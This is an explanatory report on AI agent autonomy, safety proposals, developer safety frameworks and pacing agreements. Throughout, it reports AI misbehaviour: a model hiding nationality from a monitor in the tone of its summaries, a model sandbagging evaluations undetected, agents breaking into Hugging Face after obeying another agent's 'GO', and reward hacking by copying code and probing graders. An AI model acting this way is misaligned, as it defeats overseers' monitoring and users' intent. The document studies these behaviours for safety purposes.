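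Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and could act only by answering questions. Its world model would generate theories about what caused the data it has seen, and its inference machine would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

The world model weighs each theory by how simply one can state it and how well it fits:

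weight of theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory)

The inference machine then averages over the theories, after scaling the weights to add up to one:

P(answer | question) = sum over theories of weight × P(answer | question, theory)

Suppose two equally simple theories fit the evidence equally well. One implies that a proposed action has a 40% chance of causing serious harm, and the other implies that it is harmless. Averaging the two gives a 20% risk, which is far too high for a cautious operator. A model trained in the ordinary way might settle on the second theory alone and confidently approve the action.

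The system also has to separate what is true from what people write. A language model learns to continue text, including text by people who are lying or mistaken. The Scientist AI would instead treat "someone wrote X" as the observation, and the truth of X as one possible cause of it alongside others, such as the writer's motives.

Several features are meant to keep the system from acquiring goals. It answers each question with no memory of earlier ones. Its training objective has a single correct solution, so in principle it cannot choose an answer for its effects. A theory that includes a hidden agenda takes more bits to state, and 10 extra bits cut its initial weight by a factor of 1,024. Because a forecast can influence the event it predicts, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

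For research, the system would propose the experiments likely to yield the most information, and people would carry them out. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of that rule, and block the action if that probability were too high.

Most of this was still a research plan in 2025, and the paper openly describes the gaps. Researchers had tried the inference methods only on narrow subjects, with theories short enough for a much smaller network than leading AI systems use. A correct answer is guaranteed only as computing power grows without limit, so a real network would only approximate that answer. A guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it.

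The easiest way to defeat the plan for a non-agentic system would be to put the system in a loop. A user could ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. AutoGPT did much the same with GPT-4. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to screen such questions, and say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

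### Rewarding foresight instead of results

A less drastic proposal keeps agents but changes how developers train them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later payoff and neither looks wrong alone.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts the choice of each action to increase the total of present and future rewards:

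reward now + all later rewards

An early step that makes the final score easier to fake therefore becomes more likely, whether or not anyone understands why it helped. MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

reward now + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another model, estimates how useful each step will be for the rest of the task without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible in advance. Its training gives it no reason to set up a trick that works ten steps later, because that success is never credited to the step that set it up.

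The team tested this on simulated loan applications with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model. In the first step, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. In the second, the model accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow did so only 70% of the time, which meant the model could score higher if it conveyed nationality without the monitor noticing.

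The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers swapped the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance dropped sharply. It had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher earning $61,468 and spending $61,113 as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio," but warned that an English teacher with the same finances had "very little disposable income." The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationality made no difference to its performance.

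In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment shows that training on outcomes can produce a hidden code, but it's weaker evidence that monitoring causes a model to hide information.

The method has to be applied strictly. In one variation, the team replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulated result: a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the copy's decision was scored. The hidden code came back because the model could again earn reward for its first step by steering the second.

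Because MONA relies on an overseer's approval, it can miss good ideas that look bad. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. When the training score is unreliable, though, a lower score doesn't always mean worse performance. In a coding experiment, the model wrote its own tests and then a program to pass them. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests, because the ordinary model had learned to write easy tests.

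MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that just returns the expected answers, so the developer must keep steps small enough to judge. An agent that takes several hundred steps would need several hundred sound forecasts, whereas end-to-end reinforcement learning needs one check at the end. The experiments with language models had only two steps each, so they don't show how well MONA would work over several hundred. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, in which developers could still detect and patch reward hacking, and proposed it for much stronger ones.

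### Whether tools can stay tools

The idea that AI can be useful without acting is older than today's agents. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2011. His example was Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the driver, whereas an agent would calculate the route and then drive it.

The main objection to this case comes from Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and it is partly economic. If human checking takes half the time of a process, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. If checking takes a tenth of the time, the limit is a tenfold gain. As the AI improves, the person becomes the bottleneck and eventually a source of errors. In chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, victories increasingly came from human mistakes by about 2007. People also want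 results more than advice, so Gwern expected users to choose agents unless the agents were considerably worse.

The essay's other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources. AlphaGo reached about professional strength by learning to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. An agent can also behave as a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should at least match the best tool.

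Gwern was right about the demand for agents, as the popularity of Codex and Claude Code shows. But Gwern's argument about intelligence proves less than it seems to, because many of its examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely. A system can make those choices without preferring any outcome in the outside world. Bengio and colleagues plan to have a system choose informative experiments, which is one of Gwern's examples, and to have people run them. AlphaGo is a harder case for them because it learned by trying to win, though only inside a game. Even if an agent can match any tool in ability, it isn't necessarily as safe.

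The researcher Eric Drexler argued on economic grounds in 2019 that specialized AI services would win out over general agents, despite the benefits of agency. Sales of general coding agents since then are evidence against his view, at least in software. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* accepts that people could turn safe tools into dangerous agents, but points out that they could also misuse the methods behind a safe agent, so the risk is no special reason to give up on tools.

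A tool might even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool looking for the best plan within its owner's resources has to consider the most capable of those resources, which is the tool itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training AI systems to be effective makes them more driven. If so, avoiding autonomy would mean giving up some training on hard problems, as well as scaffolds and cursor control.

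These objections show that a single company will struggle to avoid building agents while its competitors sell them, but not that building agents is safe. They arguably strengthen the case for a ban like the one Cohen and colleagues propose, because a law would bind the competitors too. Bengio and colleagues also see global coordination as the only way out of the race, and hope that governments would be more willing to agree if they had a safe way to get AI's benefits.

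### The programs in late 2026

While developers pursued autonomy, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to work on an alternative. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The governments of Canada and Germany had provided CAN$300 million by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

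The guardrail has become the most prominent part of the project. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that LawZero had produced by July for a non-agentic AI that watches other models and blocks their actions. The 2025 paper already planned a guardrail as its first step, in case companies built agents despite the risks. Companies did build agents, and they could adopt a guardrail without giving up those products.

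Bengio still calls autonomous agents the central threat. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, he treats the year's incidents as cases of misalignment. In October, he urged researchers who put safety first to quit the leading companies (*If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*; Bengio, 2026).

LawZero's difficulty is scale, because its guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agents it checks, and the Canadian and German money is less than 4% of what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. LawZero could adapt existing models, as the 2025 paper proposed for the short term, instead of training its own from scratch. But its guardrail would then start from a model that had learned by imitating people, and the full Scientist AI was supposed to avoid learning that way.

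## The case for pacing agents by agreement and by safety tests

Many people at AI developers want to keep building capable agents, but only as fast as safeguards improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), thinks of pacing as developers taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, which need not mean a fixed delay.

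This position keeps much of the appeal of the other two. People still get useful agents, and developers still learn from using them, but a developer whose safeguards fall behind has to catch up before it trains anything stronger. The decision to slow down depends on what models can do in tests, so nobody needs to predict when agents will become dangerous. The timing also fits Christiano's reasoning, since he valued days late in development more than early ones.

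To pace agents, developers need two things that are hard to get: tests that show when safeguards are falling behind, and enough assurance about their rivals to slow down without losing their competitive position.

### How safety frameworks treat autonomy

Developers describe their tests in safety frameworks, published policies that tie safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, treated autonomy as a danger in its own right. A model that could replicate itself and adapt without help would have triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint that called only for more testing and faster preparation. It no longer thought such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, justified the stricter standard. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the benchmark for autonomy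 at the time was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, which is above that range.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for autonomy alone. One threshold covers models that people rely on heavily, that can access sensitive systems, and that are autonomous and devious enough to carry out lasting sabotage. Another covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

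OpenAI made a similar change. Its earlier framework tracked "model autonomy" as a risk category, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Long-range autonomy and self-replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack.

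| Threshold or category | What reaching it triggers | Does it limit research? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotage by a misaligned model | A public account of the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | Not automatically |
| Anthropic: automated research | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests, outside review | Only in two competitive situations |
| OpenAI: long-range autonomy | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is also rated High or Critical in a tracked category | No |
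| OpenAI: High in a tracked category | Security controls during development and safeguards before release | Partly; in cybersecurity, large-scale internal use also needs safeguards |
| OpenAI: Critical in a tracked category | Safeguards during development | Yes, a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's reason for the change was that it did not yet understand well enough how long-range autonomy would cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk also has to be measurable, and METR's trouble with long tasks suggests that long-range autonomy was hard to measure. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked the decision. OpenAI's framework itself contains a good argument for his side, which is that a model with both hacking skill and long-range autonomy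 might get around isolation and monitoring, and so undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. Fifteen months later, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

Both companies also accept weak autonomy as evidence of safety. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that can support a model's release, and Anthropic says the argument that a model poses little risk of sabotage may at first rely heavily on what the model can't do. Training models for longer tasks weakens these arguments, so a developer that makes agents more autonomous also needs better evidence about how they behave.

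That evidence may be getting harder to collect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Under the 2025 framework, evaluators who can't overcome this problem should assume a high estimate of the model's true ability. This would help, but only if evaluators know that a model might be holding back.

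### What happens to research at the threshold

Neither policy limits how long a task a developer may train a model to do. OpenAI's halt at the Critical level is the strongest restriction on research, and it ends once the company has specified safeguards that meet its own standard. The model then needs those safeguards throughout development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

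Astra was the first model to test the rule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later, after holding back some of its training over the summer. The threshold led to stronger safeguards and some delay, but it was not a permanent limit on capability. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already said that the company needed a broader approach than the framework provided. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate measures for research, internal use and release.

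The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic had once committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research.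 It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

What remains is a commitment to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- Anthropic has a significant lead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses the lead.
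- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither covers a close race against competitors with weak safeguards, which is when a pause would hurt a company most and perhaps be most needed. This gap matters more now that Anthropic says in its amended securities filing of November 2026 that it has met the automated-research threshold. The company can still pause at any time, but that is a much weaker assurance than a promise to do so. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

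### The competition argument

Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge is an example of the prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Invented numbers make the structure clear. Suppose developers A and B compete for a market worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Each also suffers an expected loss from AI disasters, which is 1 if both pace themselves, 3 if one races and 4 if both race. Subtracting the losses gives this table:

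| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A races** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 6 by racing or 4 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing or −2 by pacing. A therefore races either way, as does B, and each gets 1 rather than the 4 it would get if both paced.

The result depends on how much the developers fear a disaster. Multiply the disaster losses by k. Pacing alongside a rival that also paces is better than racing ahead of it when

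5 − k > 9 − 3k, or k > 2.

Pacing while the rival races is better than joining the race when

1 − 3k > 5 − 4k, or k > 4.

Between 2 and 4, each developer wants to pace if the other does and to race if the other races. Some company leaders describe a similar position. Semafor reports that Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but they could not slow down unilaterally. If they mean it, reliable information about rivals would be enough to change what they do.

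Verification can help even in the original table, where k is 1. Suppose each developer promises to pace only as long as the other does. One that cheats gets 6 until its rival notices, and 1 once both are racing. If the cheating goes unnoticed for a fraction d of the agreement, the cheater's average payoff is

6d + 1 × (1 − d) = 1 + 5d,

which is less than the 4 it would get by keeping its promise as long as d is below 0.6. In a ten-month agreement, inspectors would have to catch a cheater within six months. This assumes that the honest developer can catch up afterward. If the cheater used its head start to automate its own research, it might keep the lead, and inspectors would have to catch it almost immediately.

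Governments could also change the payoffs directly by penalizing racing. A penalty of more than 2 would make pacing the better reply to a rival that paces, and a penalty of more than 3 would make it better whatever the rival does. Another option is to remove legal obstacles. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, has pointed out that a slowdown agreed between competitors raises antitrust problems.

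The US government has already intervened in releases. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Such restrictions reduce the income from racing, but they leave a company free to train stronger agents and use them internally. An effective agreement on pace would also have to cover that training and internal use, and bind more than two developers, since one holdout can give all the others a reason to race again.

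### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It wanted developers to be able to check that rivals had slowed or stopped, and that nobody could use the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the table's terms, Anthropic was asking for verification before it would promise to pace. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that few people expect anyone to meet that condition soon. A few days after Anthropic's call, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

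Employees took up the idea in "Pacing the Frontier," a statement published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signers ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They don't ask any company to slow down now, or say how dangerous AI must become before a slowdown begins or how long one should last. They worry most about AI that does AI research, which depends on the kind of long-horizon agent their employers are building.

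Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers soon after publication, a little under half of them at Anthropic. He quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. The statement had more than 1,300 signers by 4 August, according to a congressman's endorsement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026).

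The modest request helps explain why so many people signed, since someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want the means to carry one out. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the statement understated the danger. He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90%, and that officials would close a bridge at once if engineers were arguing over the same odds of its collapse. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures.

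By September, the company leaders were going further. Amodei's essay called for an immediate slowdown, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported that Altman had joined the call. According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Amodei also proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry, and Altman and Musk responded favorably. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps by Anthropic, including delaying its next large training run.

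### Can a developer warn and race?

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risks, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," which The Next Web covered in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite its decision in February to drop the pause commitment. The signers, who disagree about much else, range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI progress, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

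Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of a company that is winning the race. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a pause mechanism a week after filing to go public, and that some observers wondered whether the call was a way to stir up hype. Anthropic denies an earlier accusation by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, that it was seeking "regulatory capture," meaning rules that would hold back its rivals.

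The payoff table can't show who is right about Anthropic's motives. A developer that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown might keep racing until it got one, and so would a developer that wanted only the good publicity. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, such as opening training to inspectors, supporting binding rules, or delaying a model while rivals continue. The old pause commitment was evidence of this kind, so critics have reason to trust Anthropic less without it, even if the company's argument about competition is sound.

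Other critics think the companies are too willing to slow down. American developers and policymakers fear that a unilateral slowdown would give China the lead, and Axios reports that Chinese models with downloadable weights are closing the gap. The economic stakes are also high, because about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI. These concerns are a serious objection to one country pausing indefinitely, but they have less force against the July statement, which asks for international tools. Some experts suggest a verified deal with China modeled on nuclear arms control. A country that is ahead can also delay somewhat before it loses its lead, which is the reasoning behind the first of Anthropic's two remaining commitments.

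People who doubt the danger object instead that the table leaves out the harm of getting AI's benefits later. Amodei himself recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterward. If a joint slowdown deprives each side of benefits worth c, it is worthwhile only when 3k is greater than c. Someone who thinks disasters are very unlikely will set k near zero and see little reason to slow down, even with perfect verification.

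### Putting human control first

Microsoft has proposed limiting what agents do, whatever the pace of development. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, reports that under the code models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. OpenAI's long-running model instead looked for ways past the limits of its test environment.

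A developer can adopt such a ranking without waiting for its rivals, and customers may prefer an agent that stops when it should. Training a model to follow the ranking is difficult because end-to-end reinforcement learning favors a model that gets past a restriction over one that stops, unless the developer detects and penalizes the violation. When Microsoft published the draft, the company had not yet used it in training. It plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

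## What dangers autonomy adds to a capable model

In its 2024 case for computer use, Anthropic assumed that an agent has much the same skills as a chatbot built on the same model. Even when this is true, the agent can do more harm because it acts directly on files, accounts and other people's computers, reads material written by strangers, and may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at its work.

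An agent can cause harm by making a mistake, by obeying an outsider who hijacks it, by serving a user with bad intentions, or by pursuing something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025), a report on the risks and safeguards of its web-browsing agent Operator, divides the risks similarly, into hostile websites, harmful user requests, and harmful mistakes by the model. It has no separate category for a model that cheats to complete its task, a risk that became the main worry in 2026.

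| Danger | With a chatbot | With a long-running agent | Effect of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | A person reads a wrong answer and may act on it | The agent acts on its own error and builds on the result | Enlarges the danger |
| Hijacking | Outsiders have little to gain if the model only answers its user | Web pages, emails and other agents' messages can redirect its actions | Largely creates it |
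| Misuse | The user gets advice and has to carry it out | The agent does the work | Enlarges it |
| Unintended goals | The user gets a misleading answer | The agent has hours to find a way around a restriction | Enlarges it, and training for long tasks can create it |

### Accidents over many steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent makes an error on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors in time, the chance that all n steps end well is

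(1 − e(1 − r))^n

If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps and repairs none of them, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). An agent that repairs half its errors completes the task 61% of the time, and one that repairs nine in ten completes it 90% of the time. But on a 1,000-step task, even the agent that repairs nine in ten succeeds only 37% of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, but in practice errors cluster. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half its tasks and errs on 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes about 57% of its 100-step tasks without an error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. Those runs can go very badly. Operator often made mistakes when editing text on a screen, and some of these compounded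 until it ran out of time trying to fix them.

An agent can also do damage while trying to fix a problem. The long-running model that OpenAI tested in 2026 tried to end every process it had permission to end on a machine where all its commands were hanging. Its command to do so timed out before it ran, and OpenAI judged the incident low-severity.

Some errors can't be repaired. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. At a rate of five such errors per 100 tasks, and again assuming independence, a user who hands over 20 tasks has a 64% chance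 of at least one.

OpenAI cut this risk by about 90%, mainly by having Operator ask the user before it finalized an action such as a purchase. That would lower the chance of a serious error over 20 tasks to about 10%. On some sensitive websites, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

Both safeguards need a person at the screen, so they offer little protection when an agent works overnight. A developer could have the agent hold irreversible actions until someone approves them in the morning, but later steps often depend on those actions. Much of the extra risk of accidents therefore comes from the goal of long-horizon autonomy itself, which is to have agents work without the person who would have caught their mistakes.

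### Hijacking through what the agent reads

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as parts of the same input, so it can mistake an attacker's text for an instruction.

If each page has an independent chance q of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijack over n pages is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each page independently has a 1% chance of containing a malicious instruction that the agent follows, the agent has a 63% chance of following at least one over 100 pages. Learning to repair mistakes helps less here than with accidents, because one such instruction may be enough to cause harm and the agent may see no sign that anything went wrong.

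In practice, q depends on what share of pages carry an attack and how often the model obeys one. If one page in a thousand carries an attack and the model obeys one attack in ten, q is 0.01%. The risk is then 1% over 100 pages but 63% over 10,000, so an agent that is fairly safe on an afternoon's errand can be unsafe as a permanent assistant. Independence also fails here, because attackers adapt and, once they find wording that works, can put it on many pages.

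OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had each fooled some older version of the model. A program checked whether the final version complied. With no safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of cases. Adding instructions to its prompt lowered this to 47%, and the full set of safeguards built into the model lowered it to 23%. Staff reviewed the remaining cases by hand and found only one truly concerning. These percentages can't be used as q, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before and no attacker was adapting to the new defenses.

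OpenAI added a separate monitor that watched the screen and paused Operator when it suspected a prompt injection. On 77 attempts from earlier testing, it missed one. After testers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day, though it could patch only against attacks it had seen.

Longer tasks also produce more false alarms. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. That rate hardly matters for a short task, but a task of 300 screens would have about a 64% chance of at least one needless pause. Developers who want agents to run for days will be tempted to make such monitors less sensitive.

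In 2026, agents also took instructions from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, recognizing in its written reasoning that the user had asked for something else. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and went ahead. No human attacker was involved. OpenAI has since started building tasks that train its models to distrust unauthorized instructions.

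### Misuse

A chatbot that answers a criminal's question leaves most of the work to the criminal. An agent can also do the work, and one person can run many copies of it. When OpenAI opened Operator's model to outside developers in March 2025, it warned of automated spam and fraud at greater volume. A compliant agent also removes the risk that a human accomplice will refuse or go to the police.

Operator refused 97% of harmful tasks in an internal test, and OpenAI had it turn down some legitimate but risky ones, such as banking transactions. Its limited ability also reduced the risk of misuse. It completed only 1% of a set of tasks on automating biological design work, partly because it misread long strings of letters on the screen. Developers can't rely on this protection for long, because they will want to fix such errors.

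Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can train away its refusals and run it without a monitor. OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to match the capabilities of its July agents soon, and warns that people may deliberately use those models for attacks.

### Why long tasks can reward cheating

End-to-end reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned the reward. Say that an agent solves a task honestly on a fraction s of its attempts and passes by cheating on a fraction c. The share of rewarded attempts that involve cheating is then

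c / (s + c)

If the honest success rate s is 40% and the cheating rate c is 1%, cheats make up about 2% of the attempts that training reinforces. If s falls to 1%, they make up half. If the model never solves the task honestly, every reward goes to a cheat, however rare cheating is. Developers need hard tasks to train stronger agents, and s is small on hard tasks.

Persistence makes an agent more likely to find a loophole. An agent with a 2% chance of finding one in each hour of work has a 38% chance of finding one in 24 hours. An agent that stops and reports that the task is broken gets no reward unless the developer specifically rewards such reports. Customers also want an agent to keep going, as long as the task is possible and the methods are acceptable.

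*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, describes four training games, each with a deliberate loophole, such as letting the model evaluate its own work. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

OpenAI found the same thing in ordinary training. During the training of a model that later took part in the Hugging Face break-in, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behavior. One agent, told to recreate a software package, obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. In its reasoning, the agent questioned whether this was allowed, then moved on with "We just need solve. Fine."

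Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead direct what the model learns from detected cheats into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. They tested this only on small models with simple monitors, where it prevented cheating, including some that the monitors could not detect. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent completed a task and reward it for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

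### Learning what the grader wants

An agent that exploits a faulty test may have learned only that one trick. A more worrying possibility is that training has taught it to work out what the grader (the automated process that scores it) rewards, and to do that even when its users or developers want something else. The two possibilities are hard to tell apart, because a model that does whatever the grader rewards will behave as intended whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

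*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to separate them. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capability training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's implied the reverse. The team used documents because a model might disbelieve the same claims in a prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

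Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A version from early in training broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

The late version therefore behaved more honestly than the early one when honesty appeared to be rewarded. A developer that tested only in that condition would have concluded that training had improved the model. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless style choices, such as the type of quotation marks, though the strength of the trend varied by test.

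The study doesn't show how released models behave, since those go through safety training. It compared different amounts of reinforcement learning and didn't test whether longer tasks make the tendency worse. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The tendency may therefore depend on how, and how much, a developer trains its models.

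The variety of tasks may explain this. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework that quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common. The team checked this framework, called trait selection decomposition, against real training runs. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

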